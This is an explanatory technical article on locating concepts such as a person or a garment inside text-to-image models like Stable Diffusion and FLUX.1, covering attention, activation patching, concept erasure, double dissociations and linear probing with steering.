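# Locating a Person or a Garment Inside a Text-to-Image Model, and What Probing Backward from the Image Can Show

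## How a prompt becomes an image

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Two widely used families are Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, and the trained network can then combine things that may never have appeared together in a training image. For example, a picture that matches the prompt "Albert Einstein wearing a yellow raincoat" must have a recognisable face, a coat of the right colour, and the coat on the man. The person and the garment are each a concept, meaning something that a prompt can describe and a viewer can recognise. The whole phrase describes a compositional concept, which is made of those concepts and a relation between them. Researchers who study the internals of these networks want to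 know whether the person, the garment and the link between them depend on different components, meaning parts that an experimenter can measure or change separately.

### From words to vectors

A tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds padding tokens to bring the list to a fixed length. A second network, the text encoder, turns every token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match captions with images. This encoder has 12 blocks, according to *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). In each block, a token's vector takes in information from the vectors of other tokens, so the output for "raincoat" may already carry information from "yellow" and "Einstein".

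The meaning of a phrase is often concentrated in one or two of its tokens. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, encoded whole prompts, kept the output vector of one token, replaced all the others with vectors from a prompt made only of padding, and generated an image from the result. The encoder's tokeniser splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican by itself. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was enough. In 89% of cases at least one token could stand for its whole phrase, and usually only one or two could. When the rest were removed, 98% of the images that had matched their prompts still did. If "Albert Einstein" behaves like these phrases, the rest of the model may receive most of its information about him in a single vector.

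The information that vector can contain depends on how the encoder was trained. FLUX.1 takes its token vectors from T5, a Google language model trained only on text (Greenberg 2025, *Demystifying Flux Architecture*). Since T5's training included no photographs of Einstein, his face must come from a later part of the model or from FLUX.1's second, much coarser text input, a single pooled vector that CLIP produces for the entire prompt.

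### From noise to a picture

The image-making part of the model works on a compressed version of the image rather than on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an encoder that compresses an image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z_0$, and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels in one pass. FLUX.1 shrinks each side eightfold, so a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid with 16 numbers in each cell. The decoder has little effect on the content. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, their paper on the larger Stable Diffusion XL, attribute most of the semantic composition to the diffusion model and improve the decoder only for fine local detail.

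During training, the developers mix random noise into the latent of a real image:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise drawn from a normal distribution, $t$ is the noise level, and $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so at the highest level almost nothing of the image remains. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, then has to estimate the noise. Training lowers this quantity:

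$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the caption, $\tau(y)$ is the set of vectors from the text encoder, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the squared length of the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images, captions, noise samples and noise levels. The formula measures only the error in the noise estimates. It has no term that favors keeping famous faces in one set of weights and coats in another, so if such a division exists, it arose because it improved the estimates.

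To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes a part, and repeats. Each pass is called a denoising step. Podell and colleagues drew comparison images in 50 steps, while FLUX.1 schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1, can generate an image in four. All steps use the same weights, so identifying an activation (the numbers a component outputs while the model makes one particular image) requires specifying the step as well as the place in the network.

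Newer models train the network to predict a different target. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, mixes image and noise along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the direction $\epsilon-z_0$. FLUX.1 uses the same scheme. The change matters little for locating a person or garment inside the model, because one network still runs many times on a latent that gets cleaner.

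A model run exactly as trained tends to follow its prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. In training, the developers replace the caption with an empty one at random, so that a single network learns to work with and without a prompt. In generation they run it both ways at every step and exaggerate the difference:

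$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Here $c$ is the encoded prompt $\tau(y)$, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, $w$ is the guidance strength, and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the estimate that the sampler uses. Suppose the network estimates 0.5 for one number in the latent with the prompt and 0.3 without it. At $w=2$ the combined estimate is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Many texts and programs instead give the guidance scale as $1+w$, which is 3 in this example. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that, in this convention, a scale of 0 ignores the prompt and a scale above 1 pushes the image away from what the model would draw without a prompt.

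Guidance can make the effect of altering a component look larger in the image than it is in the network. If a change moves the prompted estimate but not the unprompted one, the combined estimate moves $1+w$ times as far. FLUX.1[dev] does not do this calculation as a separate step. *NanoFLUX* (2026) notes that the model's makers distilled guidance into its weights by training it to imitate a guided model. It needs only one pass per step, with the guidance scale as an extra input.

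### Attention, and the layers around it

The prompt's vectors reach the image through cross-attention. In the form that Rombach and colleagues gave it,

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The layer uses three learned matrices to compute queries, keys and values. Each image position has a query, a row of $Q$, computed from its current activation. Each prompt token has a key and a value, rows of $K$ and $V$, computed from its text vector. The layer takes the dot product of every query with every key and divides it by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each. For each position, the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the values.

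An invented example with $d=4$ shows the arithmetic. An image position where the chest will be has the query (1, 1, 2, 0), and we keep only three tokens of the prompt.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | (1, −1, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| yellow | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| raincoat | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (2, 6) |

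The position receives about (2.2, 6.4). A position where the face will be has the query (−2, 0, 2, 2), which reverses the scores to 4, 2 and 0, so it receives about (6.8, 3.0). The tokens and the network's weights are the same for both positions, but the results differ.

In the table, "raincoat" has more than seven times the attention weight of "Einstein" at the chest, yet the two contribute similar amounts to the first number received, 1.3 and 0.9, because Einstein's value for that number is much larger. A map of attention weights therefore doesn't quite show how much each word influences the image. For this reason, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, score a concept's tokens by weight and value together. Real layers also run several such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices.

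Self-attention uses the same formula, but the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In the denoising network that sequence is the image, so a patch of sleeve can take in information from a patch of face. In the text encoder, self-attention lets tokens affect one another. Attention is usually followed by an MLP, a small network that transforms each position independently of the others.

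Each of these layers adds its output to its input through a residual connection. At a given step and position, the activation after many layers is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added: $h_L=h_0+\sum_{\ell}(a_\ell+m_\ell)$, where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what attention and MLP contribute in block $\ell$. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses this sum to study FLUX.1. We can therefore ask how much a given layer added to the representation of Einstein, though twenty layers can each add a small part of it.

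### Three designs

Early text-to-image models mostly used a U-Net for denoising, and recent ones increasingly use transformers, as *SHIFT* (2026) describes. A third family of models does not use denoising.

| Model | Image network | Text encoders | How the prompt enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4/1.5 | U-Net, 860 million weights | CLIP | cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion XL | U-Net, 2.6 billion | two CLIP-type encoders | cross-attention, plus a pooled vector |
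| FLUX.1 | transformer, 12 billion | T5 and CLIP | joint attention, plus a pooled vector |
| Infinity | next-scale transformer, 8 billion in one version | Flan-T5 | cross-attention, plus a starting token |

A U-Net shrinks the grid through a series of "down" blocks, passes it through a middle block and enlarges it again through "up" blocks. Cross-attention, self-attention and residual convolution layers alternate throughout, and Basu and colleagues count 70 of them in Stable Diffusion's U-Net. The U-Net doesn't change the text vectors, so every cross-attention layer receives the same vectors for "Einstein" and "raincoat" at every step. An experimenter can therefore give one of these layers a different prompt without changing the text that the others receive. *Padding Tone* (2025) contrasts these fixed vectors with those in the transformer models, which change as the image forms.

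Esser and colleagues' multimodal diffusion transformer turns 2 × 2 patches of the latent into image tokens. Text and image tokens pass through separate sets of weights, called streams, but share a single attention operation in which any token can take in information from any other. Cross-attention and self-attention are therefore no longer separate layers that can be switched off independently. In FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues count 19 of these double-stream blocks, followed by 38 single-stream blocks that process text and image with shared weights. A 512 × 512 image becomes 1,024 image tokens, which are processed alongside 512 text tokens. Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium keeps the streams separate in all 24 blocks, 13 of which have an additional attention operation for image tokens only.

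Joint attention makes a word harder to locate because it lets padding tokens pick up information about the prompt. These tokens leave FLUX.1's text encoder with almost none, but *Padding Tone* found that they gain some during denoising and that images made without them often lack important details. Halfway through denoising, some of the network's information about the raincoat may therefore be at a position where the prompt has no word.

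*Infinity* (2024), from researchers at ByteDance, starts with no noise. It builds the image as a sequence of maps $R_1,\dots,R_K$, from very coarse to fine, and learns the probability

$$p(R_1,\dots,R_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p\big(R_k\mid R_1,\dots,R_{k-1},\Psi(y)\big)$$

where $\Psi(y)$ stands for the text vectors and each factor is the probability of the next map given the prompt and all the coarser maps. The model predicts all positions of one map at once, enlarges the map and adds it to the sum of the earlier ones. Its blocks contain self-attention over the coarser scales, cross-attention to the prompt, and MLP layers, so much of the machinery is familiar. Scales take the place of denoising steps: for 512 × 512 images Jiang and colleagues worked with ten of them.

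### Where the name and the garment can meet

Information about the person and the garment can first mix in the text encoder. In CLIP's text encoder, word order matters because a token can take in information only from tokens before it. In "Albert Einstein wearing a yellow raincoat", the vector for "raincoat" can carry information about Einstein, but the vector for "Einstein" cannot carry information about the raincoat. The reverse is true of "a yellow raincoat worn by Albert Einstein". In T5, a token can take in information from tokens both before and after it.

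Kaplan and colleagues measured how often such mixing happens. They took 15,950 pairs of items from ordinary test prompts, generated an image from one item's vectors alone, and had a vision-language model check whether the other item appeared. In FLUX.1[schnell], it did in about 11% of pairs, nearly as often from earlier words to later ones as the reverse. In "a green dog", the vector for "dog" carried no visible green. The test detects only a second item that becomes visible, so it would miss a name that changed just the cut of a coat. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators 81% of the time. They give no separate figure for famous people in garments. Their nearest case is "runway", which tended to produce fashion shows after "businesswoman" and airports after "businessman". On this evidence, the name and the coat probably leave T5 largely separate, though this isn't guaranteed. In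 models that have a pooled vector, that vector still merges the whole prompt.

Information about the man and the coat mixes as early as the denoising network's first attention layer, because softmax weights are never exactly zero and every image position therefore receives at least a trace of every token. But traces of both at one position are far from enough to represent that the man is wearing the coat, and a model can draw the right man and the right coat but put the coat on someone else. Attention averages information across tokens, while an MLP can respond to the combination of face and coat information at one position. Self-attention can bring such information together from different parts of the picture, such as the collar and the chin.

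Information also passes from one denoising step to the next through the latent. Once the latent contains a rough yellow shape below a rough head, later steps can take the arrangement from the image itself. Mazur and colleagues confirm that the computation moves from prompt-driven to image-driven as denoising goes on. A component that matters for the raincoat at the first step may therefore play no part in it at the last.

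Researchers can inspect all of this only in models whose weights are available. They therefore use models that anyone can download, mainly Stable Diffusion from 1.4 to 3.5, Stable Diffusion XL, the dev and schnell versions of FLUX.1, and lately Infinity. FLUX.1[pro] is available only through its sellers' interface. With a closed commercial generator, an outsider can vary the prompt and study the pictures but cannot record an activation or switch off a layer. Kaplan and colleagues faced this limit with Google's Nano-Banana. Even when a model's weights are open, its training data may not be. The first Stable Diffusion models learned from subsets of the public LAION collection, but Black Forest Labs has not disclosed what FLUX.1 learned from, so nobody outside the company can check whether its training data included a picture of Einstein in a raincoat.

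## What it means for a concept to have a location

The statement "Einstein is in the ninth cross-attention layer" could mean that a researcher predicted from that layer's activations whether Einstein would appear in the image. It could also mean that switching the layer off removed his face, or that copying its activations into a run with a different prompt made his face appear. A layer can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so a claim about location is ambiguous unless it names the test.

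### Components, regions, moments and weights

A concept's location is a component of the network, such as a layer, an attention head or a neuron, not a region of the picture. A raincoat covers a patch of the image, and an attention map can show which positions gave the word "raincoat" the most weight, but the same layers process the coat, the face and the wall behind them. Outlining the coat therefore does not show which components produced it.

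A concept can also be located in time, at the denoising steps where it takes shape. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tests this timing separately from the weights. It uses versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that seven methods had edited to stop drawing a given object or art style. One method, UCE, changes only cross-attention weights, so that the concept's name leads to something else. When the UCE model was given an ordinary prompt, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 4.4% of its images. When the original model ran the first 5 of 50 steps and the UCE model finished the image, recognition rose to 42.7%. With 10 original steps it reached 62.1%, compared with 78.0% for the original model alone.

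The edit had mostly stopped the model from starting to draw the concept. Later steps may only have sharpened an outline that was already there, but the edited model could also draw the concept without one. When the researchers used optimisation to search for a new input vector, recognition reached 71.2%. So the weights that link a word to an object are not necessarily the ones the model needs to draw it.

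Locating a concept in a model's weights also differs from locating it in activations. Causal tracing restores original activations in a run with a corrupted prompt. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) point out that these activations depend on the input. Their own method scores individual weights. They also cite Hase and colleagues, who found that editing layers that causal tracing had not picked out could also change facts stored in language models. An edit may therefore work in a place that the information does not normally pass through.

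### Four claims about a component

Let $y$ be the prompt "Albert Einstein wearing a yellow raincoat" and $y'$ a corrupted version, "a man wearing a yellow raincoat". Both runs start from the same noise. Let $u_i(y)$ be the activation of component $i$ at a given step, and let $s_q(y)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly the final image shows concept $q$. For Einstein, a face-recognition program could provide this score. We write $s_q(y;\,i\leftarrow y')$ for the score when the model runs on $y$ but component $i$'s activation is replaced with $u_i(y')$.

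| Claim | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| $q$ is readable at $i$ | A simple function $g$ exists such that $g(u_i(y))$ predicts, for new prompts, whether the image shows $q$ |
| $i$ is sufficient for $q$ | $s_q(y';\,i\leftarrow y)\approx s_q(y)$ |
| $i$ is necessary for $q$ | $s_q(y;\,i\leftarrow y')\approx s_q(y')$ |
| $q$ and $r$ are separable | Removing some set of components $S$ brings $s_q$ close to 0 and leaves $s_r$ as it was; removing another set $R$ does the reverse |

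Readability is the easiest to establish, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. But it is weak evidence about what the network uses. Residual connections carry forward what each layer adds, so a probe could detect Einstein at twenty layers in a row even if only the first added the information and only the last used it.

The tests for sufficiency and necessity both change activations during the run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide focused on language models, stress that neither result implies the other. They call the sufficiency test "denoising" and the necessity test "noising". Since those words have another meaning in diffusion models, "restoration" and "removal" are clearer here. Researchers also call removal "ablation", especially when they set an activation to zero.

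"Sufficient" means sufficient with the rest of the network in place. A restored activation already contains the results of all earlier computation in the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring that neuron restores the answer, although the head is just as necessary. Similarly, restoring a late layer in an image model could bring Einstein back even if earlier layers had done most of the computation needed to produce him.

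Whether an activation appears necessary depends on what the experimenter replaces it with. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activations were nearly constant across questions. The model depended on that steady signal, but the test gave no evidence that it carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris. Zeroing a layer of an image model could likewise spoil every face, whereas inserting its activations from "a man wearing a yellow raincoat" tests whether the layer carries information specific to Einstein.

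Even when a test correctly shows that a part is necessary, it can suggest the wrong function for that part. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip of an early games console and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing some of them stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but not the other two games tested. These transistors do simple jobs such as addition and have no special connection with any game, so it would be wrong to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. Tests on three games could not reveal that. For the same reason, testing a neuron on three portraits could not establish that it is specific to Einstein.

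### A network with two parts

Suppose only two parts of a network, A and B, affect whether Einstein appears. Each can have its original activation or a corrupted one, which gives four states. The last two columns show the score for Einstein in two versions of the network.

| A | B | How the experimenter gets there | Either part is enough | Both parts are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | normal run | 1 | 1 |
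| corrupted | original | remove A, or restore only B | 1 | 0 |
| original | corrupted | remove B, or restore only A | 1 | 0 |
| corrupted | corrupted | corrupted run | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, removing A changes nothing because B still produces the face, but restoring A alone brings the whole face back. The removal test therefore suggests that A is irrelevant, while the restoration test suggests that Einstein is located there. In the second version, the results are reversed, because removing A destroys the face and restoring A alone has no effect.

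With two parts, removing A leaves the same state as restoring only B, and the experiments differ only in the run they compare it with. The part that does more by itself therefore ranks first in both tests. With four parts, the two tests can rank the parts differently. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a toy circuit that adds the outputs of an "either" pair and a "both" pair. Suppose A and B are the "either" pair, which contributes 0.6 to the score as long as one of them works, and C and D are the "both" pair, which contributes 0.4 only when both work.

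| Part | Score after removing it | Loss | Score after restoring only it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (or B) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C (or D) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

C and D rank first under removal and A and B rank first under restoration, though neither experimenter has made a mistake. Two studies of the same image model may therefore disagree about which layers matter for a face only because one tested by removal and the other by restoration.

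Chen and colleagues call these pairs OR gates and AND gates, and add a third type, the ADDER, whose parts contribute independently. They looked for all three types in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They classed a connection as OR if they found it only by restoration, as AND if they found it only by removal, and as ADDER if they found it both ways. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one made little difference to OR gates. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, and for ADDERs, removing the second did a lot more damage. The OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, while AND connections usually came from components with different functions. In an image model, two attention heads that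 both carry Einstein's name would be a likely OR pair.

Real backups are seldom as perfect as A and B. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost effect, so removing a component still showed the other 30%. Testing every combination of removals would expose the backups completely, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, whereas the 70 layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net have about $10^{21}$ subsets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a more practical standard, under which restoration must bring the behaviour back, removal must destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit must preserve it, and the effect must hold on new examples.

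### Separability

The first three claims each concern one concept, but asking whether the person and the garment have different locations involves two. Neuropsychologists have long asked the same question about mental abilities. Their standard evidence is the double dissociation, in which one patient has lost one ability but kept another, and a second patient shows the opposite. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives an example from reading. One patient read every regular word and every invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Another read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has one system for known words and another for spelling rules.

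Both halves of the test are necessary. If removing some components destroys Einstein's face and leaves the yellow coat, almost any damage might have done that, because a recognisable face depends on fine detail and a yellow coat does not. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact, in which two tasks use one shared resource in different ways and the amount of damage determines which task is impaired more. That explanation is much harder to sustain if removing other components destroys the coat and spares the face, so a factorial test scores both concepts after every removal.

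Chance can also produce this pattern. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a single-mechanism network that showed apparent double dissociations, and explains them as the tails of a bell curve. Among hundreds of random removals from an image model, a few will damage the face more than the coat, and a few will do the opposite. A convincing result has to recur with new noise and new prompts, and exceed what random removals of the same size produce.

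A reliable double dissociation still doesn't prove that the network contains two modules. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained one small network to form the past tenses of both regular and irregular verbs. The undamaged network got all of them right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it scored 75% on regular verbs and 22% on irregular ones. When they hid the regular ending in most training examples, it scored 38% on regular verbs and 97% on irregular ones. Both kinds of damage came before or during training, whereas researchers remove parts of an image model after it is trained. But McClelland and Lupyan also describe a 1995 network by Plaut that learned to connect written words with meanings. Damage to one set of connections after training mainly hurt abstract words, and damage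 to another set mainly hurt concrete words, though a single system handled both.

Bullinaria disagrees in part. He and Chater found that networks with fully distributed processing produce only single dissociations if they are large enough that no single neuron acts as a module. He attributes the conflict with Plaut to terminology, but accepts that general damage to such a network can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular words and rare regular ones. For the raincoat prompt, the safe, modest reading of separability is that some removals affect the person and not the garment, and others do the reverse. Both concepts may still pass through many of the same components.

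### Forward tests and backward inference

Restoration and removal are forward tests. The experimenter changes a part of the model, generates the image again from the same noise and compares the two pictures, so any difference must come from the change. In backward inference, the experimenter starts with a finished image or a label such as "Einstein" and tries to work out which internal states or training data produced it.

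The difficulty is that different causes can have the same result. Take the network in which either A or B is enough. An image of Einstein is compatible with three internal states: A alone, B alone, or both. If $r$ is the internal route and $x$ the image, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'}P(x\mid r')\,P(r')}$$

Suppose the model uses A alone in 20% of its successful runs, B alone in 30% and both in 50%, and produces the same picture each time. Then $P(x\mid r)$ is equal for all three routes and cancels, so the probabilities of the routes given the picture are still 20%, 30% and 50%. The investigator learns nothing about the route from the picture. A label is even less informative, because many different pictures fit it.

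In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a real image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They studied training images that the model had memorised and could reproduce almost exactly. For one such image, they started from 100 sets of random numbers in place of the encoded prompt and adjusted each for 50 steps until the model produced the picture. All 100 succeeded. The resulting inputs remained far apart, and the activations they caused in the first denoising step, with identical noise, differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that produce different memorised images. Many images satisfy "Einstein in a raincoat", whereas only a near-copy of one photograph counted here, so a concept probably allows at least as much variety. However, these inputs came from optimisation, and no user would type a prompt that encodes to them. The experiment shows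 that many different inputs and activations can lead to the same image, but not how much of that variety occurs with ordinary prompts.

An investigator who has the weights, prompt, starting noise and sampler settings as well as the image can rerun the model and reproduce its activations. Finding which activations mattered takes a forward test or an estimate of one. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the effect of setting each weight to zero by multiplying the weight by the rate at which a score for the concept changes with it. They calculate these rates by working backward from the score. In 1,000 trials with random groups of weights, the predictions correlated well with the measured changes. Such estimates can still fail when parts of the model are redundant. Chen and colleagues show that linear estimates of removal miss OR gates altogether, because a small change to either part has no effect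 while the other is working.

### Reasons to expect locations, and reasons for doubt

One argument that concepts can have locations is that many concepts are rare. Very few images contain Einstein, so a network can represent him with a sparse feature, a direction in activation space that stays near zero for almost every other prompt and rarely interferes with anything else. Individual neurons sometimes behave this way too. Yavuz describes a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire in which Qwen3-32B, a large language model, answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed 18 selected neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed from the same layers.

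Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small number of weights hold each concept, and that removing them leaves other concepts unaffected. They set about 0.1% of the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to zero for each of ten objects. When they removed "parachute", the share of parachute images that a classifier recognised fell from 96.2% to 2.0%, which strongly supports concentration. But the average for the other nine objects also fell, from 76.2% to 68.9%, and removing "garbage truck" lowered the average for the others further, from 77.4% to 63.7%. Removing Rembrandt's style could also alter Caravaggio's, which the researchers attribute to shared components. If similar painters overlap, Einstein may well overlap with other elderly men with white hair.

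The main reason for doubt is redundancy. Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons in three small language models on two-step questions like the *Lion King* riddle. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked every possibility in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, so behaviour alone could not single out one of them as the location. Training similar networks on several tasks at once reduced the number of valid explanations, up to about four tasks. An image model has far more to do, which may leave less room for spare copies, but it also has many more weights.

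The two positions conflict most directly over memorised images. *Finding NeMo* (2024) identified neurons responsible for memorisation and removed them with little effect on the model's general performance. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) found that different sets of memorised prompts led to very similar neurons, and concluded that memorisation is local. Kowalczuk and colleagues then repeated both kinds of removal. With the original captions, the share of memorised images that the model could still reproduce fell from 98% to 20% with the first method and to zero with the second. With optimised inputs, it rose again to 99% and 72%. The removed weights had been necessary for reproducing the images from their captions, but the images were still in the model. Removing ten times as many weights with the second method did eliminate the images, but it seriously damaged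 everything else the model drew.

The location of a concept may also change with the prompt. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the others and looked for the smallest group that changed the image as intended. In Stable Diffusion XL, five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control objects, whichever object the prompt named. In DeepFloyd, the group that controlled who appeared as the British monarch began at layer 6, while the one for the president of the United States began at layer 12. In a model like DeepFloyd, researchers would have to test many prompts that name Einstein before they could assign him to any layer.

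## Reading concepts from activations: linear probes and language decoders

To test whether a concept can be read from a model's activations, a researcher records the activations during a normal run, labels the finished image, and then looks for the activations from which that label could be predicted. A linear probe predicts one fixed property from a layer's activations, such as whether the image will show a raincoat. A language decoder is a language model that takes activations as part of its input, and it can answer many questions about them in ordinary words.

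### The probing procedure

To look for the raincoat, a researcher could generate a few thousand images from the prompt "a photo of a person in the street" and save the activations of every layer $l$ at every denoising step $t$. A separate program, often based on CLIP, then examines each finished image and assigns the label $y=1$ if the person is wearing a raincoat and $y=0$ if not. A layer produces one vector for each image position, and the researcher usually averages these into a single vector $h_{l,t}$ per image. A logistic-regression probe then estimates

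$$P(y=1\mid h_{l,t})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_{l,t}+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are chosen during training to fit the labels. The researcher trains a separate probe for each combination of layer and step, tests the probes on images left out of training, and compares the probes' accuracies to see in which layers, and how early, the raincoat becomes readable.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If one person in ten wears a raincoat, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time. The probe also learns the labelling program's mistakes, so if the program labels yellow jackets as raincoats, the probe will learn to find yellow jackets. Averaging activations across the image discards most of the information about where things are, so a probe trained on those averages is a poor way to check whether the coat is on Einstein or on the man beside him.

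A further problem is that a prompt that doesn't specify a person will almost never produce Einstein, so the probe would have no positive examples. The researcher would have to name him in some prompts, and the probe could then succeed by detecting traces of his name, even at a layer that has no information about his face.

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used probes to test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents the depth of a scene, although it was trained without depth information. They kept 617 generated images, used one vision model to outline the main object in each and another to estimate the depth, and trained their probes on 246 of the images. Each probe made a prediction at every position, without averaging across positions, so its output formed a map. They compared each predicted outline $A$ with the labelled outline $B$ using the Dice coefficient,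 $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. At the last of 15 denoising steps, probes on the self-attention layers in the second half of the U-Net averaged 0.85, while the best result from a network with random weights was 0.30.

The outlines were readable early. By step 5 the average was 0.84, even though the partly denoised images still looked like noise to a person and the program that had outlined the finished images could not find the objects in them.

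An accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads, so Chen and colleagues also changed the activations. They moved each outline 90 to 120 pixels along both axes of a 512-pixel image, then adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe found the object at the new place. In 1,851 images made this way, the median Dice coefficient between the requested outline and the one in the picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the baseline. The model therefore used at least part of the information the probe had found. Every picture has a layout, though, so this result may not apply to a face that appears only when someone asks for it.

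### Choices that the prompt leaves open

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, applied the procedure to pictures of people. The prompt "a photo of a person" does not specify gender, age or hair colour, so the model has to fill them in. The researchers generated about 3,000 images, mostly with Stable Diffusion 1.5, labelled them with a CLIP-type classifier and trained probes on the averaged activations directly after each self-attention and cross-attention layer.

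For gender, the self-attention probes were generally more accurate, and both kinds did best near the middle of the U-Net. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that when the prompt has no word for gender, cross-attention has none to pass on, so the choice must start in the random noise. In their account, self-attention may then spread and reconcile early cues from different parts of the picture, such as hairstyle and lipstick.

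To test whether the model uses these activations, they steered them. A trained probe's weights point in the direction that best separates the two labels, so they scaled $w$ to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the activation:

$$s=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert_2},\qquad h'=h+\alpha s$$

This raises the probe's score by exactly $\alpha\lVert w\rVert_2$. In an invented example with $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $b=-1$, the activation $(0.5,\,0.25)$ has a score of −0.5, or a 38% probability that the picture will show a woman. Setting $\alpha=2$ changes the activation to $(1.7,\,1.85)$, which raises the score to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. The score rises by construction, so the experiment is to let the model continue from the changed activation and see whether the picture shows a woman.

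Zaleska and colleagues began steering only after the first 15 steps, because the probes were less accurate before that. They changed only the pass that includes the prompt, so classifier-free guidance would have enlarged the effect. Their practical aim was to reduce bias in the model's output. They measured success by the distance between the proportions of groups in the images and a target distribution, so lower numbers are better.

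| Change to Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Retraining cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Retraining self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

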